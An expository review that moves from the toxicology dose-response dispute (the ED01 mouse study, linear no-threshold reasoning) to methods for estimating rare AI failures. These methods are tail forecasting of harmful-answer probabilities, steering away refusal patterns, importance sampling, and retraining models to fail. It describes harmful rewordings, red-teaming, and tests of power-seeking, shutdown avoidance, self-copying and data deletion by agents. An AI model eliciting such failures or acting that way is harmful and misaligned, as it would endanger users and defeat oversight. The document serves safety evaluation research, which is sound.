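The National Center for Toxicological Research, a US government laboratory, fed 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen, to far more mice than an ordinary study would use. The experiment included 24,192 female mice in 81 treatment groups, with seven concentrations from 30 to 150 ppm and an untreated control. It was called ED01, for the effective dose that produces tumors in 1% of animals above the background rate. Ordinary studies of the time could not detect increases smaller than 4% to 6%. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence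 Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a review for the UK Food Standards Agency, describes the experiment and the dispute that followed.

The mice developed liver and bladder tumors. In its summary, the laboratory reported a nearly linear response over the tested doses and rejected the idea of a threshold, a dose below which the chemical has no effect. A task force of the Society of Toxicology reanalyzed the data, accounting for when each tumor appeared. It concluded that the dose-response curve for bladder tumors was clearly not linear and that the chemical had no effect on the bladder below 60 ppm.

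In *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination*, the laboratory's scientists Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues (1983) replied that the task force's favored formula fitted the data less well than the task force had supposed, and that another of its formulas predicted too many bladder tumors in untreated mice. Two reviewers, Purchase and Auton, later plotted the same tumor counts in two ways. The threshold looked strong when only the dose was on a logarithmic scale, but less evident when both axes were. They also calculated that detecting the small rise in bladder tumors at the lowest dose would have required 27,000 mice in that group alone, more than the whole experiment used.

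Biology may explain part of the disagreement. A report published by the National Academies Press describes a hypothesis that high doses of this chemical both damage DNA in the mouse bladder and make its cells divide faster, which multiplies the damage. At low doses, only the DNA damage would remain. The bladder curve would then bend sharply without a threshold, so the risk at low doses would be lower than an estimate based on high doses, but still above zero.

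Mantel and Schneiderman (1975), in *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking*, had already called "mega-mouse" experiments at very low doses futile. They were right that such experiments could not settle the question of thresholds, but the mega-mouse study did measure responses near 1% much more precisely than ordinary studies could. Even if everyone had accepted one curve for the bladder, they would have agreed only about risks around 10,000 times larger than one in a million.

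### Adding to a process already under way

The theory behind the straight line comes from Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), who considered chemicals that speed up a process already causing cancer. About one in five Americans developed cancer at the time. If a new chemical contributes to the same process, everyone effectively has some dose before being exposed to it.

Let H(D) be the cancer rate produced by a total effective dose D, where H can have almost any smooth, rising shape. Without the new chemical, everything already acting on the body amounts to a dose D₀. The chemical adds βd, where β converts its dose into the same units. For small d,

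H(D₀ + βd) ≈ H(D₀) + βH′(D₀)d,

where H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at D₀. The first term is the existing cancer rate, and the increase is proportional to d. The only requirement is that the curve be rising at D₀. It need not be linear anywhere else, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

This makes a large difference for the purely quadratic curve. Squaring D₀ + d gives D₀² + 2D₀d + d², and when d is small the middle term is far larger than the last. Suppose that 1% of animals get the tumor anyway, by the same process, and that the tested dose again has an extra risk of 10%. At a ten-thousandth of that dose, the extra risk is about 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in a billion. A straight line from the point of departure gives about 1 in 100,000, only about twice the extra risk on the curve.

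In 1976, Crump and colleagues calculated how much a straight line can overstate the risk at low doses when cancer develops in several stages. If the tested dose doubles the background rate, the line overstates the risk by at most 44%, however many stages there are. If the dose raises the rate to about 100 times the background, the line can overstate the risk 22-fold. The line's accuracy therefore depends on how common the disease already is.

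The argument can still hold if single cells have thresholds. If those thresholds vary and some lie close to D₀, a little more of the chemical pushes a few more cells over theirs. The argument also implies that Mantel and Bryan's slope of 1, which they chose to be cautious, may not be cautious, because their curve starts from zero dose and keeps flattening as the dose approaches zero.

A rat experiment that Idahosa-Taylor describes fits the theory fairly well. Richard Peto, who had also worked on the 1976 paper, and his colleagues gave almost 5,000 rats two nitrosamines in their drinking water. The strain often developed liver tumors without treatment, and below 1 ppm the extra liver tumors were roughly proportional to the dose, occurring in about 25% of rats at 1 ppm and 2.5% at 0.1 ppm. Untreated rats never developed tumors of the esophagus, and the rate of those tumors was not proportional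 to the dose. The evidence at the lowest doses is weak, because the researchers had only 20 liver tumors there even after pooling both chemicals and both sexes.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the chemical joins a process already under way. In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) find this plausible for chemicals that damage DNA, because a mutation in a single cell can lead to a tumor. For most other diseases, they argue, the body resists small disturbances, and illness begins only when its control systems fail. For the chemical to add to the background cases, those cases must also be the same disease, with the same cause, as the ones it produces. The team includes consultants and a scientist from Dow Chemical, who have an interest in the answer, but these conditions do follow from the 1976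 derivation.

They also point out that, even when the conditions hold, the argument shows only that the curve has some positive slope at zero. It doesn't show how large that slope is or below what dose the curve becomes straight, so it doesn't by itself justify drawing a line from the point of departure. The toxicologist Kenneth Bogen built an example in which the slope near zero is much smaller than the high doses suggest. Crump (2016), in *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*, conceded that this can happen but thought the example highly artificial, since it mixes two responses, one of which the background has already used up. Crump expected responses at high and low doses to have some relationship in practice. That expectation about biology is reasonable, but the argument doesn't prove it.

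Some toxicologists have also argued that differences between people make the dose-response curve linear at low doses, even without background disease. The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* lists population variability among the factors that "smooth and linearize" the curve. Rhomberg and colleagues reply that variability only spreads the curve out. Crump agreed with them on this point and outlined a proof that if every individual's curve is flat at zero dose, the average of those curves generally is too. Variability can still leave a population without a threshold if some people's thresholds are arbitrarily close to zero.

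### What could count as a dose in an AI test

A dose has to be something that changes the failure rate p. The number of episodes, N, is therefore not a dose, even though the chance of at least one failure, 1 − e^(−Np), has exactly the form of the one-hit curve. Running more episodes leaves p unchanged, just as exposing more people to the same dose leaves each person's risk unchanged.

Pressure in the prompt is one possible equivalent of dose. *PropensityBench* (2025) sends an AI agent increasingly insistent messages from simulated managers and other authorities about deadlines, performance or scarce resources, and records the level at which the agent first uses a tool it should avoid. Models differ in how much pressure this takes. The results form a curve of response against pressure, but unlike in an animal study, each agent goes through the levels in order. The cumulative count of failures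 can therefore only rise, and a failure at level five may be partly due to the four levels before it. Testing each level in fresh episodes would separate the effect of that level from the effect of earlier ones.

*Steering* comes closer to a real dose. Researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers, multiplied by a coefficient, to a model's internal activity while it runs. As with milligrams, a coefficient of 0 adds nothing and a coefficient of 10 adds twice as much as 5. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used coefficients from 0 to 20 on 100 prompts, with patterns related to refusal, and recorded the strength at which the refusal rate moved by 10 percentage points. That strength is very nearly a point of departure, although the effect here is an increase in refusals, which are usually the safe response.

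Mantel and Bryan assumed that a higher dose never lowers the response, but this can fail under steering. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested five steering strengths on the model Qwen3.5-27B with 313 harmful requests and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. The count was low under weak steering and low again under strong steering, where the output became incoherent. Toxicologists have a similar problem with very high doses. Bailer and Smith left the highest butadiene doses out of their analysis because the multistage curve did not fit them.

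The share of harmful material in the training data can also serve as the dose. *No Safe Dose* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve from pharmacology to an image generator trained with different shares of unsafe pictures. The effect reached half its maximum when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe. The curve predicted that 26.3% of outputs would be unsafe at a share of 9.6%, and the measured figure was 26.4%. This was a real prediction but an easy one, because the curve had almost leveled off at its ceiling of about 27%. The match is weak evidence about very small shares, where the curves in the table diverge.

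*Alignment Backfire* (2026) goes further. It applied safety interventions in varying proportions to groups of language-model agents in 16 languages and measured an unwanted side effect called dissociation. Since a line with a bend at the median fitted no better than a straight one, the paper concludes that "There is no safe dose." The data cannot support that conclusion, because a test for one bend in the middle of the range cannot detect a threshold near the bottom. More generally, Crump objected to Bogen that any set of dose-response data is consistent with both a threshold and a straight line down to zero.

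These papers use the vocabulary of toxicology and some of its dose-response curves. It is still a hypothesis that extrapolating from strong to weak pressure or steering predicts rare failures correctly, and the comparison with toxicology could fail in several ways.

The most basic problem is that the pressure a prompt puts on a model has no scale. A milligram means the same in every experiment, and two half-doses make a whole one, but nobody can say what a prompt with 10,000 times less pressure would look like. If one tester numbers four levels of pressure 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another numbers them 1, 4, 9 and 16, results that form a straight line on the first scale will form a curve on the second. The shape at the low end, which determines the result in the worked example, therefore depends partly on how the tester numbers the levels.

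Steering strength provides a usable dose scale, but a developer wants to know how often the model fails at zero dose, when it is unaltered. Toxicologists measure this background rate in untreated animals and extrapolate to estimate the risk that a small dose adds. If strong steering produces failures in 10% of episodes, a tester would see around 300 failures in 3,000 runs whether the unaltered model fails once in 10,000 episodes or never.

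Users' prompts, by contrast, cover a whole range of doses. The expected number of failures is the sum of N × p over all levels of pressure. Suppose that one in 10,000 of 100 million episodes is as hostile as the test, and that 10% of those fail, producing 1,000 failures. If the other episodes are mild, they add 0.1 failures at the lowest rate in the table and 100,000 at the highest. At the lowest rate, hostile episodes cause almost all the failures, so the developer would learn more by counting hostile prompts than by debating the shape of the curve.

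The argument from additivity applies only partly to AI tests. If pressure strengthens a tendency that already causes some failures in ordinary use, a little pressure should add failures roughly in proportion, as in the 1976 derivation. But hostile prompts may instead cause failures through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never trigger, such as persuading the model that it is playing a character. Those failures would have no background rate to add to. As with the mouse bladder, a tester would have to find out how the failures happen before trusting a linear extrapolation from their rates.

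Treating capability as a dose is even harder, because a more capable model is a different system and the extrapolation goes beyond the highest dose anyone has tested. The closest equivalent in toxicology is extrapolating from mice to people.

AI testers can run far more trials than toxicologists can. They can choose a scale, measure failure rates where failures are common, record what each curve predicts for much milder conditions, and then test those predictions. In 3 million episodes, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 failures, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 30. If either the log-probit or the quadratic prediction from the table were correct, testers would most likely see no failures, so even with this many episodes they could not tell which of the two was right.

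## Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

Without a scale for how hostile a prompt is, testers need another way to rank prompts. Jones and colleagues rank them by elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a failure. They then extrapolate from the few riskiest prompts in a sample of 1,000 to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt among 100,000 will be.

This kind of forecast can work even when every test episode passes. A model that answered 1,000 prompts safely may have had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on one of them and a one-in-10,000 chance on another, but the failure count is zero for both. The tester can measure such chances by running each prompt many times, or can calculate the chance of a specific answer without sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words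 in an answer gives the chance of exactly that answer.

### What the forecasts are for

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000), for example, is the level that the riskiest 0.1% of prompts reach. Jones and colleagues use forecasts of Q(n) to estimate three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts in deployment. The forecast is simply Q(n).
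- *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. If Q(n) equals the threshold, the behavior frequency is 1/n.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once.

Worst-query risk matters most when someone can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly, as with a jailbreak. Aggregate risk better reflects ordinary use, where users send most prompts only once.

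### From ten scores to a power law

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the method first converts each one to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with the probability. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half.

The next step uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Suppose the highest of n independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers values whose tail falls off slowly, the Weibull family covers values with a hard upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers many familiar cases in between, including the bell curve.

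Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets its location and β its spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is almost exactly ε for tiny ε, the whole expression is very nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. So if S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

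log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative.

To estimate a and b, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a line by ordinary least squares. The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b, and the forecast score is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b instead, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the version with the plus sign.

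Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q by the same factor, which is below one because a is negative.

The researchers expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimization, so its result might follow a similar power law. The analogy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

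### A worked example

Suppose a test shows that the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability, Q, of one in a million, and that Q is one in 10,000 for the top 1-in-1,000 prompt. Then −log Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and under the power law it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the prompt | −log Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
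| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 30% |

The probability rises a hundredfold between the two measured points, then about 22-fold, 8-fold and 4-fold over the next steps. The increases shrink because a probability can't go above one. In this example, a is −5.7 and b is −19.5. With the sign printed in the paper, the formula would give the 1-in-1,000 prompt a probability of 99% instead of 0.01%. The error is probably only in the text, since forecasts made with that sign would have been useless.

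The same line gives the behavior frequency. About one prompt in 2.6 million, or 38 in 100 million, would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

Averaging the elicitation probability over all prompts gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, so 100 million prompts answered once each would produce around 130 failures. More than four fifths of those would come from prompts between the 1-in-1,000 and the 1-in-a-million level. The very worst prompts add little because there are few of them. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure is about 12%, even though the worst prompt is likely to have only around a 2% chance of causing one.

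If the developer had run the 1,000 test prompts once each and seen no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 300,000 failures in 100 million episodes. The forecast of 130 is about 2,300 times lower. Both figures require independent episodes, but the forecast also requires the line to stay straight well beyond the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. One was giving dangerous information, which they tested with 19 questions about chemical and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, meaning the model before its training as an assistant. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with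 measurements on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The experiments on misaligned actions tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might give a model, covering 21 fields of work such as sales and medicine. The model then answered 107 two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

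The baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores, and so assumes that −log p is log-normal. The table gives the average size of the error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
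| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

These forecasts are rough and uneven. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For worst-query risk, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or about 2,500-fold. The forecasts improved with larger samples, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the researchers went from 900 prompts to 90,000.

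The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's were too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, so this favors the Gumbel method. The paper assumes an unbiased forecast would be too low 50% of the time, but even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would fall below the worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them is from the riskiest 1/n. By that standard, the Gumbel method leans further toward overestimates than the paper suggests. The baseline underestimates only slightly more often than a perfect forecast would, but its errors were larger.

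The baseline does especially badly on behavior frequency because a small error in the height of the tail becomes a large error in how far out the curve crosses the threshold. Its error also rose from 3.3 with 100 prompts to 4.0 with 1,000. But the baseline both uses a different curve and fits it to ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Fitting a bell curve to only the top of the distribution would have been a fairer test of the straight line.

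The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because the questions have only two options, so the worst probabilities are often already high and there is little room to be wrong by orders of magnitude. A forecast is most useful when no test prompt has yet made the model favor the misaligned option. In those cases, the average error in probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the Gumbel method had no clear advantage. They also note that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model does in open-ended work.

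The experiments on dangerous information mostly used stand-ins for harm. For worst-query and aggregate risk, they measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence word for word. For behavior frequency, they measured the chance that it would write a key term after it had already written the start of that sentence. An attacker could exploit that chance only by writing the start of the model's answer. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the chance of one sentence can be much lower than the chance of harm, and the prompts most likely to produce the sentence may not be the ones most likely to produce harm.

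A smaller experiment tested behavior closer to real failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 times, or 500 times when the behavior was rarer, and an answer counted if it contained the key term. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that repeated the highest probability seen in the test. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to exact sentences. But 100 answers are too few to detect an elicitation probability much below 1%, and the largest deployment had 10,000 prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much rarer failures in the worked example.

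Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts in *red-teaming*, the search for prompts that make a model fail, to predict whether a fixed budget was better spent on many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

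### How far ten points can carry a line

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores run from about the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level, so the line covers one order of magnitude in the data. The researchers extend it by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require extending it by six. They expected the method to work for such deployments with only slightly more extrapolation, but did not test this in any of their experiments.

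Chance alone can change the line's slope considerably. The top prompt in a sample of 1,000 is nominally a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but 95% of the time its true rarity is between 1 in 270 and 1 in 40,000. If the second measurement in the worked example had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would have been 18%, and if it had been one in 100,000, the forecast would have been 0.03%. A line fitted to ten points varies less than a line through two, but the most extreme score still affects it most.

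Schwarzer and Niekum found that this noise is also biased. The method assumes that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts score above the i-th highest of m scores. That is correct on average for the share, but the line uses the logarithm of the share, and on that scale the top prompts are typically rarer than the method assumes. The fitted scores then seem to rise too fast, so a forecast from ten points tends to be too high even when the true tail is straight. This is consistent with the low rate of underestimates in the original experiments.

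The true tail may also bend. The bell curve belongs to the Gumbel family too, and its tail keeps curving on this kind of plot. A bell curve through the same two measured points would put the 1-in-100,000 prompt at 0.7% instead of 1.7%, and the 1-in-100-million prompt at 9% instead of 30%. Extreme value theory is compatible with both forecasts, much as the toxicologists' data were compatible with both log-normal and gamma tails.

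Testing for a bend takes far more than ten scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the *tail index*, which is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of which counted as the tail, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that telling two models apart takes about 390 tail values from each if their indices differ by 0.2, and about 1,570 if they differ by 0.1.

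A difference of 0.2 in the tail index changes the forecast considerably. With the same slope at the 1-in-1,000 prompt, the forecast is 1.7% if the tail index is zero, 0.4% if it is −0.2, and 9% if it is 0.2.

Zhou's results give the Gumbel assumption some support. Four models' toxicity scores appeared to have very heavy tails when Zhou analyzed them as probabilities. But on a log-odds scale, which is a sensible choice, the tail index was between −0.18 and zero, so the tails were close to Gumbel or slightly lighter. These were toxicity scores for single answers, though, and elicitation probabilities may behave differently.

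*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a different curve. It considers an attacker who makes up to N attempts at each harmful request, and assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which every attempt fails then falls roughly as a power of N. The exponent depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero, the part of the curve that a small test measures worst.

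### Kinds of prompts that the test never included

Even when the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast can be wrong if the sample is missing a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the line is fitted only to the others. In the worked example, it would forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts, even though about 20 of them would succeed every time.

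Schwarzer and Niekum looked for errors like this in real use. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44-prompt tests were typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true figure was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecast accuracy showed no trend with model size.

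Those factors are each model's worst result, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest sample that Jones and colleagues used. Larger samples sometimes produced forecasts that were too high. For one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst score among ten times as many toxic prompts as they had tested. On average the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near a ceiling that the test prompts don't reach. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct the forecast by adding the same safety margin every time.

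All these tests drew the sample and the deployment prompts from the same source. When the sources differ, the forecast can be unreliable even if the two sets of prompts closely match overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst prompts that are arbitrarily far apart. This can happen when a new kind of prompt makes up just two in every N, which barely changes the average but determines the worst of N prompts. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, testing only the mildest kind of attack and then deploying against the others raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

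Their own solution is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, so that forecasts from small samples match what happens in larger ones. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, the first attempt left models replying mostly in asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error about threefold and left normal conversation intact. The training needs many scored prompts like those expected in deployment, so it can't make the forecast account for a trick nobody has seen. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

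### Rewording a request

The rare prompts that elicit harmful answers can be simple rewordings of a request. Angell and colleagues asked the model Grok-3 to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without adding tricks. They estimated each version's elicitation probability by importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

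The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked a subset of 100 requests by sampling 100 new answers from the unaltered model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the wording that had the highest estimate. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Grader mistakes could still inflate these results, but chance errors in the first estimates can't explain them.

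A test that includes only one wording of each request samples a single point from a range of rates that can span five orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues avoid this by using up to 1,000 different prompts for the same question. However, each forecast then covers only that question, so a developer needs a separate one for every kind of harm.

Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst case on new prompts, using a simpler method than a fitted tail. If a share F of the test prompts has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

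1 − Fⁿ.

The researchers split their 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% for the test and predicted the other 70%. The predictions matched well.

This task was easier than forecasting deployment because almost all the new prompts were new wordings of requests already in the test. With 25 versions of each request, the chance that none of a given request's versions landed in the test portion is about 1 in 7,500. The formula also assigns zero probability to any prompt riskier than the riskiest one tested. It can't replace the Gumbel line for larger deployments, but the elicitation probabilities that Angell and colleagues estimate could replace the exact-sentence proxies used in that line.

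Another approach is to search for the tail and measure it directly, without assuming its shape. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. The method runs a batch of prompts, keeps the worst fraction, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If it kept the worst tenth three times and a fifth of the last batch passed the threshold, the estimated probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method took as few as 200 prompts.

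Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a second language model, so that the probability has an exact meaning. The estimates changed substantially when they switched to a different second model, so they present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts and caution against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

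## Estimating rare failures from altered models

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes a great many runs, even for a single prompt. In the experiment with 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 3.13 million answers per model, yet Llama-3.1-8B never failed on 26% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B never failed on 36%.

By the rule of three, any of those requests could still have an elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000. A tester who can't take more samples can instead alter the model so that failures become common, then use the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Reweighting* adjusts the weight of each failure for how much more likely the alteration made it. *Extrapolation* measures the failure rate at weaker and weaker alterations and extends the trend to zero alteration.

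### Importance sampling

Let o(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and a(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of o(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by a(x) changes nothing, so

Σ o(x) h(x) = Σ a(x) × [o(x)/a(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model. The tester therefore samples n answers from that model, gives each failure the weight o(x)/a(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. This method, called importance sampling, works for language models because the tester can calculate both o(x) and a(x) for any answer.

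Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not counted |
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 40% | 0.00015 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |

The original model fails once in 10,000 runs. A thousand answers from the altered model contain about 400 of A and 100 of B. Their weights add up to 400 × 0.00015 + 100 × 0.0004 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate. An estimate from 1,000 answers is typically off by about 4%. Sampling the original model directly would take 6.7 million runs to be as precise.

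Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this error. The average squared error, relative to the true probability, is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the altered model's failure rate. D is zero if the altered model produces the different failures in the same proportions as the original, and it grows as the proportions diverge. In the example r is 0.5 and D is 0.25, so the bracket comes to 1.5.

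Now suppose the altered model still fails half the time, but gives answer B only once in 10,000 runs. D rises to about 800. With 1,000 samples per test, nine tests in ten contain no B, and their estimates are 40% too low. When B appears once, its weight of 0.4 raises the estimate to almost five times the true value. The estimate is still *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but hardly any single test comes close. A tester who sees no B also gets no warning, because the sample contains about 500 failures with identical weights.

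If the altered model can never give answer B, the estimate stays 40% too low however many samples the tester takes.

Importance sampling doesn't reduce a grader's false positives either. In this example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so a single refusal wrongly flagged by the grader adds 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true probability. These mistakes are easy to find, though, because their weights are thousands of times larger than those of the other flagged responses.

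### Steered models

Angell and colleagues make their altered models by steering. For harmful requests, they average the model's internal activity over 128 such requests and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a pattern associated with refusing, and they remove part of it while the model runs. For two other behaviors, flattering the user and making up facts, they add a pattern instead.

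Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the weights less stable. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, where each ratio is the original model's probability for that token divided by the altered model's. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is about 190 million. Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel out, but a few answers can still have most of the total weight.

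To limit the weights, the researchers can mix the models, making each token's probability a weighted average of its probabilities under the original and steered models. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. With an equal mix, no ratio can exceed 2, so if the switch comes after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024. Switching early makes sense if the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses. The researchers choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

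With this method, estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The gain is far smaller than in the three-answer example, where the altered model produced both harmful answers in roughly the right proportions.

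The comparison can't show how well the method estimates probabilities below one in 10,000, because the researchers left out requests with no failures in the direct count. Yet the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer to one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, at five in a trillion. Seeing one such failure directly would take around 200 billion runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, most likely because the altered model gave no harmful answer in the sample.

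All of these experiments used single questions and models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to reasoning and to conversations, although conversations also require a simulated user. Reasoning and conversations both make the text longer, so there are more ratios to multiply.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

The automatic search needs some harmful answers to learn from, but when these are as rare as one in a billion, even a steered model may not produce any. Yang and colleagues address this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which retrains the model to fail, using a stand-in for the failure as the training signal.

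Suppose the failure is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. Training could reward a stand-in for this failure, such as a higher probability of the delete command. Many of the resulting runs would not count as failures because the agent would lack the permissions, but this only wastes samples. A stand-in that leaves out some of the ways to fail is worse, because training then makes the model less likely to fail in those ways. During training, a penalty also keeps the retrained model's token probabilities close to the original's, and the program strengthens the penalty whenever the sample weights become too uneven. The tester then samples from the retrained model and reweights the samples as before.

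The researchers tested 319 events on two models. In most of them, the event was a particular token appearing within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They chose these events because the true probability is easy to obtain, which it isn't for an event like the deletion of a database. The model assigns the token a probability at every step of an ordinary run. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, or until the end of the run if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate.

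For 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct sampling needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability, even for events as rare as one in a billion.

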